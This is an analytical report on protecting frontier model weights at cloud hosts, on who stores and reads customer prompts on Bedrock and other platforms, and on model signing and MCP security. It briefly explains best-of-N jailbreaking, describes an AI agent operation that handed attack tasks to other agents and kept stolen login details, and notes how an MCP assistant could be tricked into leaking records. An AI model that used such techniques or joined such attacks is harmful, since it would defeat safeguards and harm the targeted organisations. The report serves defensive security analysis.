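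| Who is a sophisticated insider? | How many people? | Must Anthropic be protected against a data centre manager at AWS? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with access to the systems | 50 to 100, by Habryka's estimate | Yes |
| Anyone with access to the systems, including hosts' staff | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's estimate | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves | More inside Anthropic than outside, in Karnofsky's view | Yes, unless the manager has that authorisation |

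Habryka defended the narrowest reading. He said that the five to fifteen people he had asked agreed with him, as did Claude and Google's Gemini. This is fairly weak evidence, since he chose the people and a language model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. He put the chance that a neutral judge would side with him at 75%.

The policy's wording supports him better. Anthropic attached the definition of sophisticated insiders to the words "internal employees" in a footnote. In its changelog, it justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which probably doesn't include thousands of people at three other companies. The policy also dealt with hosts separately, under the heading of third-party environments.

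Karnofsky pointed to a definition of insider threats from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, which seemed to him closer to his own reading. He argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them. Anthropic's May 2025 report gives this some support, since the company requires hosts to have "insider threat protections" of their own. A host's employee can therefore be an insider in some sense, though not necessarily the footnote's.

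Karnofsky then explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead. On his reading, a data centre manager who can reach a machine but has no permission to see the weights isn't a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic had promised to protect against that manager after all.

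Karnofsky believed it was, but added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely. Their dispute had shifted from whether Anthropic's promise covered its cloud providers' employees to whether those employees could steal the weights if they tried.

Habryka had the better argument about the wording. If someone who works on a policy has to revise his reading of a key term during a discussion, outsiders can't be expected to know what the policy promises. But this doesn't show that the weights were poorly protected, since there is little public evidence either way.

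#### Whether a host would try

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more by being caught than it could gain, and that its executives could go to prison.

Habryka mostly agreed that an attempt was unlikely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where a large company committed fraud even though being caught would do it enormous damage.

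Six per cent seems high, at least for Amazon and Google, because a discovered theft would damage their investments in Anthropic and drive away other cloud customers. But Habryka was right that the policy didn't depend on motive, because Anthropic had promised protection against certain kinds of attacker, with no exception for those who probably wouldn't try.

Another commenter pointed out that outside attackers often get in by taking over an insider's account. If Anthropic excludes a large group of people with access, it is harder to believe that the company is highly protected against organised crime, which the policy does cover. This problem doesn't require any executive to commit a crime, and it seems a more practical worry than a corporate spy in a data centre.

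### AWS's Nitro System and physical access

In the same discussion, a commenter whom Habryka answered defended the hosts on technical grounds, using AWS as an example of any competent cloud provider. AWS builds its rented machines on the Nitro System, special hardware and software that separate the customer's work from AWS's management of the machine. According to the commenter, Nitro gives AWS staff, however senior, no way to read a customer's data. An administrator with "root" access to an ordinary server can see almost everything on it, but Nitro has no equivalent account, even for maintenance.

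These limits are part of the hardware, so a manager can't waive them as easily as a company rule. The commenter quoted the security firm NCC Group, which reviewed the design for AWS and found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". If this is correct, a technician couldn't log in and copy the weights even if an executive ordered it.

NCC Group's review is good evidence about the design, but a design review can't show that AWS has built and maintained every machine correctly. The review also doesn't cover Google or Microsoft. The commenter assumed that any competent provider would have similar protections, but the two sides were arguing partly about whether all of Anthropic's hosts are competent in this respect.

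Nitro protects customers' accounts from AWS, but the account that holds Claude on Bedrock belongs to AWS. The Bedrock team is in effect the customer, so Nitro doesn't automatically keep that team out of the account. AWS may have other barriers for this. The commenter also recommended a white paper on Mantle, AWS's newer system for running models on Bedrock.

Habryka answered that people who hold a machine have great advantages over those who can only reach it through a network. They can take their time and work on the equipment itself, and they may control the records of who entered the room. Designers can make hardware resistant to tampering, but they have to protect every part that handles the weights, because an attacker needs only one weakness. He pointed to a long history of people defeating such protections, and believed that even a moderately sophisticated team with unlimited access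 to a typical machine running Claude could obtain the weights.

He based this on reading and conversations with people in the field, and had no test of the machines Anthropic uses. The commenter was right that standing next to a server is different from having access to its data. Nitro is a strong defence against a curious or bribed administrator, but it is much less certain to stop a well-funded team working on the hardware with the owner's permission.

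### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored or sent over a network. But to run the model, a computer normally has to decrypt them in its memory, where whoever controls the computer may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip runs the model in a protected area and blocks the host's own software and administrators from reading what is inside.

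The developer also needs to know that the host has really turned this protection on. Remote attestation lets the developer check from a distance, usually in the following way:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key.
2. The host starts a protected area on its machine. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software loaded there, which changes if anyone alters the software.
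3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built into it, and the host sends the result to the developer.
4. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software it has approved.
5. If everything matches, the developer releases the key in a form that only this protected area can use.

Such a system would let Anthropic learn something about how AWS was handling Claude without entering AWS's account. If an AWS employee changed the software so that it saved a copy of the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match and Anthropic could withhold the key. AWS could still keep Anthropic away from customers' data, as it does now, because Anthropic would be checking the software, not the data passing through it.

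Attestation can show that a machine is running the approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws. It also doesn't show who has physical access to the machine, and chip makers often exclude some physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. A large model runs across many chips, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

The developer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. This is easier when the manufacturer is an independent company like Nvidia. But Amazon and Google design some of the AI chips in their own data centres, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips. In that case the host would ultimately be vouching for itself with its own signature. An outside auditor could help by checking how Amazon or Google handles the signing secrets, but Anthropic would again be relying on something it couldn't verify remotely.

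Anthropic has published a paper on running models confidentially. Habryka said most of its recommendations weren't standard practice in data centres, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts didn't yet meet them. This is a reasonable guess, though a company could also publish such a paper while its hosts were already making the changes.

More recent evidence suggests that full adoption is some way off. In February 2026, Anthropic considered seven candidates for a set of ambitious security projects, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). One was to study whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research and development, but by April it had chosen two others. This choice doesn't rule out using confidential computing on its cloud providers' machines, a narrower task than using it for all research.

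For one of the chosen projects, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. It would help detect whether someone had secretly altered or replaced the model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying it.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the dispute. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer contains the detailed ASL-3 security standard that Habryka and Karnofsky argued about. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now prefers to ask what argument a developer can make that its models are safe.

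Anthropic now puts the details in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In November 2025, Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the treatment of insiders. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights" and still listed corporate espionage among the threats it defends against. The report did not clarify whether an AWS technician counts as an insider.

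According to ai.rud.is, the August report kept roughly the same scope, which includes corporate espionage but excludes sophisticated insiders. The blog also reports that Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to secure. As Anthropic adds computing capacity from more providers, whose security varies, attackers have more places to try. Better defences against misuse also make theft more attractive, because a stolen copy is one of the few remaining ways to use the model without safeguards.

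Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how a model would meet the security criteria in a partner's environment. Version 3.4 has no such requirement and doesn't discuss cloud hosts. Its closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships. Anthropic may still demand as much of AWS as before, but the change makes those demands harder for outsiders to see.

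The policy also takes almost the opposite view of competitors from Habryka's. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends defending against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined one, Anthropic could follow this recommendation without protecting Claude from them.

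This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. If Google stole Claude but guarded it as carefully as Anthropic does, it would have committed a serious crime without making a biological attack much more likely. It makes less sense to an investor in Anthropic, for whom a theft by Google might be the worst kind. Anthropic can try both to prevent catastrophes and to protect its trade secrets, but a policy that concerns only catastrophic risks doesn't commit it to the second.

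For the same models, the company recommends controls on insiders with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive. It mentions employees and contractors, but again doesn't make clear whether insiders include the hosts' staff.

In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying platform to its security goals (Anthropic, 2026). It did so because it was building its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" machines, which are rented without the cloud provider's usual layer of software. Anthropic hopes to complete a strong majority of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

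If Anthropic owns the data centre, it doesn't have to trust a cloud host, but it becomes responsible for the guards, locks and technicians that AWS has spent years learning to manage, so a new data centre isn't necessarily safer than a competitor's older one. As long as Anthropic sells Claude through Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, the copies there will also need protection. Anthropic can change its voluntary security goals, but the EU also legally requires developers to protect the most capable models.

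### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The Frontier Model Forum should be well placed to write rules for protecting hosted weights, since both developers and their hosts belong to it. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices makes two recommendations that apply directly to hosts. The first is that developers enforce a licence agreement that "extends the security controls into the distribution environment", and the second is that their access management systems clearly separate the roles of model provider and distributor.

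For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic would be the provider and AWS the distributor. The licence would require AWS to protect Claude about as well as Anthropic does, which is similar to Anthropic's stated demand for equivalent controls. A contract is a sensible tool because the developer can't install its own controls. It gives the host a financial reason to take care and lets the developer ask for audits. But it works mostly after weights have been stolen, when compensation can't make them secret again.

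The Forum also recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and requiring at least two administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. It doesn't mention encryption while the model is running, confidential computing or remote attestation. A developer could follow all the advice on encryption and still leave the weights readable in the memory of the cloud provider's machine.

The advice on insiders has a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum warns that "firm personnel" can threaten a model's security, and advises firms to monitor their behaviour and limit their access. This covers how Anthropic and AWS should each handle their own staff, but not whether Anthropic should treat AWS's staff as insiders, or how it could monitor them.

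The brief was the first in a planned series and offers only a starting point, so it would be unfair to expect it to answer everything. This group may also find it difficult to go further, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to approve guidance that treats their own employees and executives as possible thieves, and accept the burden of proving to competitors that they aren't. But Google and Microsoft also have their own valuable weights, and they would want the same proof from any company that hosted those weights.

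## Watching for misuse: who stores and reads customers' prompts

An attacker can misuse a model by opening an account, or taking over someone else's, and sending requests like any other customer. This is much easier than stealing the model's weights. To catch these attackers, someone has to check customers' prompts and, for some attacks, store them and occasionally read them. But many customers buy models through a cloud platform because the developer then never sees their prompts.

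The argument for keeping prompts is that some attacks look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Stolen accounts are also hard to spot, because a thief's requests can look ordinary until someone compares them with the owner's usual behaviour. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions.

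The argument against storing customers' prompts is that they can be very sensitive. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and Lyft's support assistant works with drivers' payment histories. Each additional company that stores this text could also leak it.

### The old rule on Bedrock

Until June 2026, AWS let nobody read prompts on Bedrock. According to the April version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, programs called classifiers automatically labelled prompts and replies by type of harm. AWS looked for repeated violations in the results and could share anonymised figures with the model's developer, but it didn't store the text. It emailed customers about likely violations and could suspend those who didn't reply. It made an exception for images of child sexual abuse, which it blocked and could report to the authorities.

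Developers couldn't see customers' prompts themselves because they had no access to the accounts that held their models. AWS's support page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* made the same promise.

This protected privacy well but limited what anyone could investigate. The classifiers might repeatedly flag an account's prompts as suspicious, but nobody could later check whether the sender was a criminal or a security firm testing its own product.

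### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had previously sold to the general public. In its launch post, AWS told Bedrock customers that they had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use the model. No other setting would work, according to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all prompts and replies, as well as human review, and planned to require the same for future models of similar capability. AWS warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

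The old rule still applied to earlier Claude models, so a company like Lyft could keep its assistant on one of those and share nothing. It would then have to do without the newest model.

AWS and Anthropic described the arrangement differently. The July version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS". In a critique published the day after the launch, the security firm Securosis (2026) suggested that both accounts could be true, because the text might be stored on AWS while Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. The storage location would then matter little to a customer whose main concern was keeping the developer from reading its text.

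Fable 5 was initially available for only three days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the model for all users, citing a US export control directive. The model later returned, and AWS's current documentation doesn't make clear whether any customer's prompts reached Anthropic in the meantime.

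### The complaint about notice

Chris Farris, who wrote the Securosis critique, accepted that customers are responsible for their own settings and that Anthropic might have a good safety reason for retention. He mainly complained that AWS gave security teams no time to prepare. One command could turn on sharing for a whole account, so anyone with the right key could start sending a company's prompts to Anthropic before its security team had heard of the feature.

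AWS has a control that lets an organisation block the sharing setting in all its accounts. But Securosis reported that AWS hadn't published instructions for using it when the model launched, although the launch post included ready-made code for turning sharing on. Existing alarms could also miss someone turning sharing on, because AWS's activity log records commands sent through the newer Mantle system under a different name from other Bedrock commands.

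The complaint about notice is convincing, though customers who did nothing were safe, because Fable 5 wouldn't run in an account where nobody had turned on sharing. The danger was that an employee who wanted the new model would turn on sharing without realising what the setting did.

Some customers objected to the sharing itself. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner who called it a "deal breaker" and a commenter who handles health data. US law requires a contract for sharing patient records, and the commenter had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. AWS is American too, so customers already faced some of this risk, but under the old rule AWS had no stored prompts to hand over. Retention creates 30 days of prompts that authorities could demand, whichever company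 holds them.

Neither AWS nor Anthropic seems to have answered Farris directly. AWS did publish advice on separating Fable 5 from other work, so that a company could allow sharing for one project and keep zero retention for the rest. *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization*, another AWS guide, explains that the blocking control stops people from changing the setting but doesn't set a value, so administrators must also set each account to zero retention.

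### How AWS took over the reviewing

AWS reversed the sharing rule around the start of September. *Change record* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that between 21 August and 2 September AWS removed the wording about transferring customers' content to Anthropic. ConductAtlas still tells customers that opting in lets AWS send their content to Anthropic. This conflicts with AWS's documentation, so ConductAtlas is more useful for its dates than for its interpretation.

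Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time. In its launch post, AWS required a new setting, "aws_review". Under this setting, Amazon staff carry out any human review, and Anthropic doesn't receive the text.

The new rule also applies outside the European Sovereign Cloud, AWS's separate cloud for European customers with strict data requirements. The current version of AWS's *Data retention*, which covers Bedrock generally, has the same rule for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, under which AWS keeps all prompts and replies for up to 30 days and does not share them with the developer.

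AWS is less consistent about which text its staff may read. The Sovereign Cloud version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but AWS writes in its data retention pages that it may review data "on any request". The narrower policy is probably closer to what AWS does, since its staff could not read every request, but a customer with confidential documents should get AWS to confirm that limit in writing.

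Customers who accepted sharing in June can keep the old setting. AWS says it doesn't share content with developers "today" and treats the setting as "legacy". But it still ranks the setting as more permissive than aws_review and describes it as a permission that AWS isn't using. If AWS resumed sharing, these customers might already have agreed to it, so they would be wise to switch.

AWS's documentation gives no reason for the reversal, but the most likely one is that customers objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that adds another "trusted data vendor" has to notify its own customers and update contracts. If AWS keeps the prompts, a Bedrock customer doesn't need to add Anthropic as a vendor. The commenter with health data could probably rely on the existing contract with AWS.

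The reversal does less to address the objection to anyone reading prompts at all. Before June, AWS promised that none of its staff would read them. The reversal may also make some attacks harder to detect, because an attacker could split the work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, leaving each company with only part of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's threat-sharing agreement could help with this.

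Keeping all traffic for 30 days is Anthropic's requirement, not a general rule on Bedrock. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. Anthropic argues that it needs to compare requests over "a meaningful period of time", but, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, it hasn't explained why this should be 30 days. The companies also word the period differently. AWS promises to keep the text for "up to 30 days", while Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30.

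### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with its cloud partners and more than 100 customers. By late November it was in public beta, and customers could keep prompts and replies on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

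A customer that adopts the full programme stores its prompts and replies in its own cloud account, encrypts them with its own keys and pays for the storage. An automated system searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop biological weapons. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains none of the prompts or replies. The customer's security staff then investigate, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider reads the conversation.

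On Bedrock, AWS runs the automated system and the data stays in AWS's environment. Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages. According to Pogorelec, support for Microsoft Foundry, a platform for AI models, was still "coming soon" in late November.

Until these tools are ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. AWS offers this only for internal use, so Lyft's support assistant might not qualify, because it serves drivers as well as staff. The AWS arrangement is temporary and ends on 31 December 2026, though the wider programme does not end then. AWS plans to go back to keeping these customers' traffic for up to 30 days afterwards, so a company that wants to avoid this should find out well before January whether it can use its own storage. Anthropic sets no end date in its policy, but reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement at any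 time, including in response to misuse.

The programme suits a large bank, which already has people who are allowed to read confidential material and trained to investigate alerts. A small company might have nobody to do this overnight. Another problem is that a customer who misuses the model would receive the warning about it. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing who is eligible, and its immediate filters and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

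OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. If other developers follow, customer-controlled storage could become a normal option for large buyers.

### The same model on other platforms

Who holds the prompts can change even when the model and the cloud company stay the same. AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, which AWS operates, and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data as it does on its own service. Google Cloud also offers Claude in two versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic.

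Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the "data processor" for each service. Legally, a data processor is a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. The table shows the standard arrangements for the Fable models, without Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its last column assumes that the data processor's terms are the main terms governing the prompts.

| Route to the model | Who runs the service | Who stores prompts, and for how long | Who may read them | Whose data terms govern |
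|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic's |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic's |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS staff | AWS's |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google, 30 days | Depends on Google's terms | Google's |
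| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic's |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, 30 days | Probably approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic's |

Where Anthropic does the reviewing, its staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system flags a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations beyond 30 days, for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

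On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor for both the version of Claude that runs on Azure's machines and the one Anthropic hosts itself. Customers might reasonably assume that Microsoft handles prompts for the Azure version, as AWS does on Bedrock. A hospital that wants to use patient records with Claude on Foundry therefore needs a health data contract with Anthropic, while on Bedrock it would look to AWS. Retention also applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a company with zero retention has to create a separate subscription for the Fable models.

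In CoSAI's framework, Microsoft would be the AI platform provider for the Azure version of Claude, and Anthropic would be the model-serving provider. CoSAI's tables of duties leave out model-serving providers, so a buyer can't use them to look up Anthropic's duties in that role.

In December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced another way to deliver frontier AI, on customers' own premises (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). Buyers will still have to ask who stores and reads their prompts, even though the machines are in their own buildings.

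### Contracts settled the question first

The rules that now apply on Bedrock came from AWS's terms of service and Anthropic's conditions for access to its models. CoSAI approved its responsibility framework two weeks before Fable 5 came out, so the framework couldn't have addressed the dispute.

At least two consortium documents are relevant to who may store and read customers' prompts, but neither settles it. CoSAI makes the developer accountable for content filtering, but this doesn't determine whether the developer may keep or read the text it filters. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix makes all five of its roles share responsibility for logging inputs and outputs. On Bedrock, Anthropic can't log customers' prompts because it never receives them, so the parties would still have to decide who keeps the log and who may read it.

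One industry body, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, influenced the outcome. The group includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, and eight of its members worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. This was closer to collective bargaining than to writing a standard, because the banks were customers negotiating with one supplier. This seems to have worked well for the banks. Smaller customers had less influence, and those that don't qualify for the programme have to accept the ordinary terms.

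Contracts can change quickly, which hurt customers in June and helped them in September. Farris also complained that AWS hadn't explained how it would tell customers if a model they already used changed its retention policy. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for advance notice of such changes and for a contract that names the exact service it covers, since "Claude on AWS" could mean either of two arrangements.

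## Specifications that became software: signed models and tool connections for agents

Most consortium guidance on AI security is advice that each company has to interpret for itself, but in two cases companies working together also produced software. Model signing lets recipients check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to the tools and data they use. Companies were already running the code for both before CoSAI published guidance on it.

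### How a developer signs a model

Companies often download open models from a hub, such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, rather than directly from the developer. Anyone who broke into the hub could swap a model for a malicious one. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) list this kind of replacement among the risks of open models and write that attackers have already exploited some of them.

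The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) set out to make such a swap detectable. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced a program that can sign models of any size or format. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the signature format so that other software could use it too.

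Signing and checking a model takes six steps:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every file in the model.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else should have.
4. The developer publishes the signed manifest as a small separate file alongside the model.
5. The recipient, such as a cloud provider or a customer, checks that the signature is valid and comes from a developer it trusts.
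6. The recipient calculates the hashes again from the files it received, and loads the model only if they match the manifest.

A model is usually a collection of files, including its weights, settings and the tokenizer that splits text into pieces, so one signature covers the whole list of files. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine old settings with new weights, and every signature would still be valid.

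CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises recipients to check a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory, since someone could alter the files in between. Developers should sign as early as possible, ideally at the end of training. If an insider tampered with a model after training and the developer signed it only on publication, the signature would certify the altered version.

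Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign malicious models in the developer's name. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, reduces this risk with certificates that are valid only briefly, so the developer has no long-lived key to lose. OMS works with Sigstore but also accepts a company's existing certificates or plain keys. This was a sensible compromise because companies could adopt the format without first agreeing on how to manage keys.

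### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. A developer can sign a model that it unknowingly trained on poisoned data, and signing doesn't make a model more resistant to an attacker's prompts.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it also writes that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", which is much too strong. If a signed model fails, the developer can't easily blame the hub for altering it, so signing may make it easier to hold the developer to account.

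Developers can also sign statements about a model, such as which dataset they trained it on or what score it reached on a test. The signature shows who made the statement, but not whether it is true. CoSAI answers that recipients can stop trusting a developer who lied. This should work fairly well with a large company that wants to keep its customers, but less well with an unknown developer who can start again under another name.

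Signing also covers only stored files. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that this leaves out a model's outputs, and suggests signing each output so that users can tell which version of the model produced it. This would be more useful to Lyft than a signed model. AWS could check a model's signature when Anthropic delivers Claude to Bedrock, but Lyft can't, because it never receives the files.

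### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs its models. According to CoSAI, it has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, so it started before OpenSSF published the format. HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle, another model hub, is also adopting OMS. Google (2025) planned to build signing into model hubs' upload process and developers' training software, so that developers wouldn't have to do anything extra.

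The software may be less mature than this suggests. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labeled "Alpha", which usually means early development, though the label may have been out of date.

It is harder to find out who checks the signatures, because a publisher can advertise that it signs its models, but a company that checks them before loading has little reason to announce it. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix requires all four kinds of provider to check, but the matrix is voluntary. CoSAI claims that signing means the risk of a hub altering a model is "completely eliminated", but this is true only for recipients who check the signature.

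CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, the developer signs the finished model. At level 2, anyone who fine-tunes the model signs the new version and links it to the original, so that a recipient can trace its history. At level 3, developers add structured information about training and testing, and the recipient's software automatically rejects models that break its rules. OMS mainly provided level 1 in 2025, though the OMS project was working with CoSAI to add more information about each model.

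The two bodies could cooperate easily because some people worked for both. Mihai Maruseac of Google leads OpenSSF's signing project and also edited CoSAI's paper. Two other editors came from Thomson Reuters, so a company that uses models helped write advice that otherwise comes mostly from technology suppliers.

### The parts of the Model Context Protocol

MCP divides a connection between an AI application and a tool into three parts. The host is the application, such as a chatbot or a programming assistant. The server offers access to something outside the model, such as a database. The client is software inside the host that manages the connection to one server.

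Suppose Lyft's support assistant used MCP. The assistant would be the host, with one client connected to a server for ride records and another to a server for payments. When a driver asked about missing earnings, the exchange with the payments server would go roughly like this:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server sends back a list, with a description of each tool.
3. Claude reads the descriptions and chooses a tool that looks up payments.
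4. The client sends the request, and the server returns the record.
5. Claude uses the record to write its reply.

The main benefit of MCP is that developers have fewer connections to build. Without a shared protocol, connecting ten applications to twenty tools could take 200 separate connections. With MCP, each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once, for a total of 30 implementations.

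A server can run on the same computer as the host or on a remote machine. Anthropic first designed MCP for a single application, such as Claude Desktop, connecting to a server on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the project. As companies moved servers onto the internet, they needed a design that could handle many users. Older versions relied on a continuous session, but in the July version each request carries all the technical details a server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it, according to a post by the maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

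### How authorisation works

For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, an established standard that gives software limited access to an account without the password. The user logs in, usually through their employer's identity system. An authorisation server then issues a token, a digital pass that specifies which MCP server it is for and what its holder may do there. The client sends the token with each request, and the MCP server checks it.

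An MCP server often has to call another service to complete a task. The Model Context Protocol security guidance forbids it from passing on the token it received. If the next service accepted that token, it might treat the request as already checked. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, because an attacker gets a trusted program to misuse its own authority. CoSAI recommends that the MCP server exchange the token for a new one that has narrower permissions and works only at the next service.

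A Model Context Protocol extension, stable since 2026, lets a company control through its identity system which servers its employees can use, so they don't have to approve each connection themselves.

None of this helps if the token is too broad. If Lyft's assistant held a token for every driver's payment history, an attacker could trick it into revealing another driver's record without breaking any rule of the protocol. Lyft would need to issue a token limited to the payment history of the driver who was asking.

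The OAuth rules also don't apply to local servers, which the host starts as programs on the same computer, usually with the same privileges as the host. This difference became important when security researchers found a weakness in how applications start local servers.

### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 and donated it about a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced on 9 December 2025. The new foundation's other first contributions were projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and AWS also supported it.

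The foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, according to a Model Context Protocol (2025) post. The maintainers, who had run the protocol until then, kept control of its technical direction. Anthropic also promised that how the project made decisions would not change.

The Linux Foundation told The Stack that it holds the trademarks and that "no single member can steer things unilaterally." This protects other companies if Anthropic ever wants to take MCP back. But the donation changed MCP's ownership more than its leadership, and Anthropic probably kept its early influence, at least at first. The maintainers have since added a lead maintainer and another core member.

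MCP was already popular with Anthropic's competitors by then. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported 97 million monthly downloads of the official development kits and support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The figure had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems can download the same package many times, so these numbers are better evidence of growth than of how many people use MCP.

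Competitors could agree on MCP more easily than on a division of responsibility because MCP benefited all of them. A model is more useful when it can reach more tools, and a toolmaker would rather build one server than a separate version for every model. If consortium members move a security duty from the model developer to the application developer, however, the application developer takes on work that the model developer no longer has to do.

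Software can also be tested, but no similar test can establish whether a company has accepted its share of responsibility. According to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) release note, the official MCP kit for the Ruby programming language passes all of the project's conformance tests.

Model signing has both of these advantages. It shares another with MCP, which is that neither specification settles who is liable when something goes wrong. This omission made agreement easier, but the question of liability came up again once people found flaws in the software.

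### CoSAI's security guidance for MCP

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts threats to MCP into twelve categories. It gives the total as "almost forty", though its main list has 34. CoSAI considers seven of these specific to MCP and eight familiar but different in this setting. The other nineteen, more than half the list, are conventional threats that security teams already know, such as stolen credentials.

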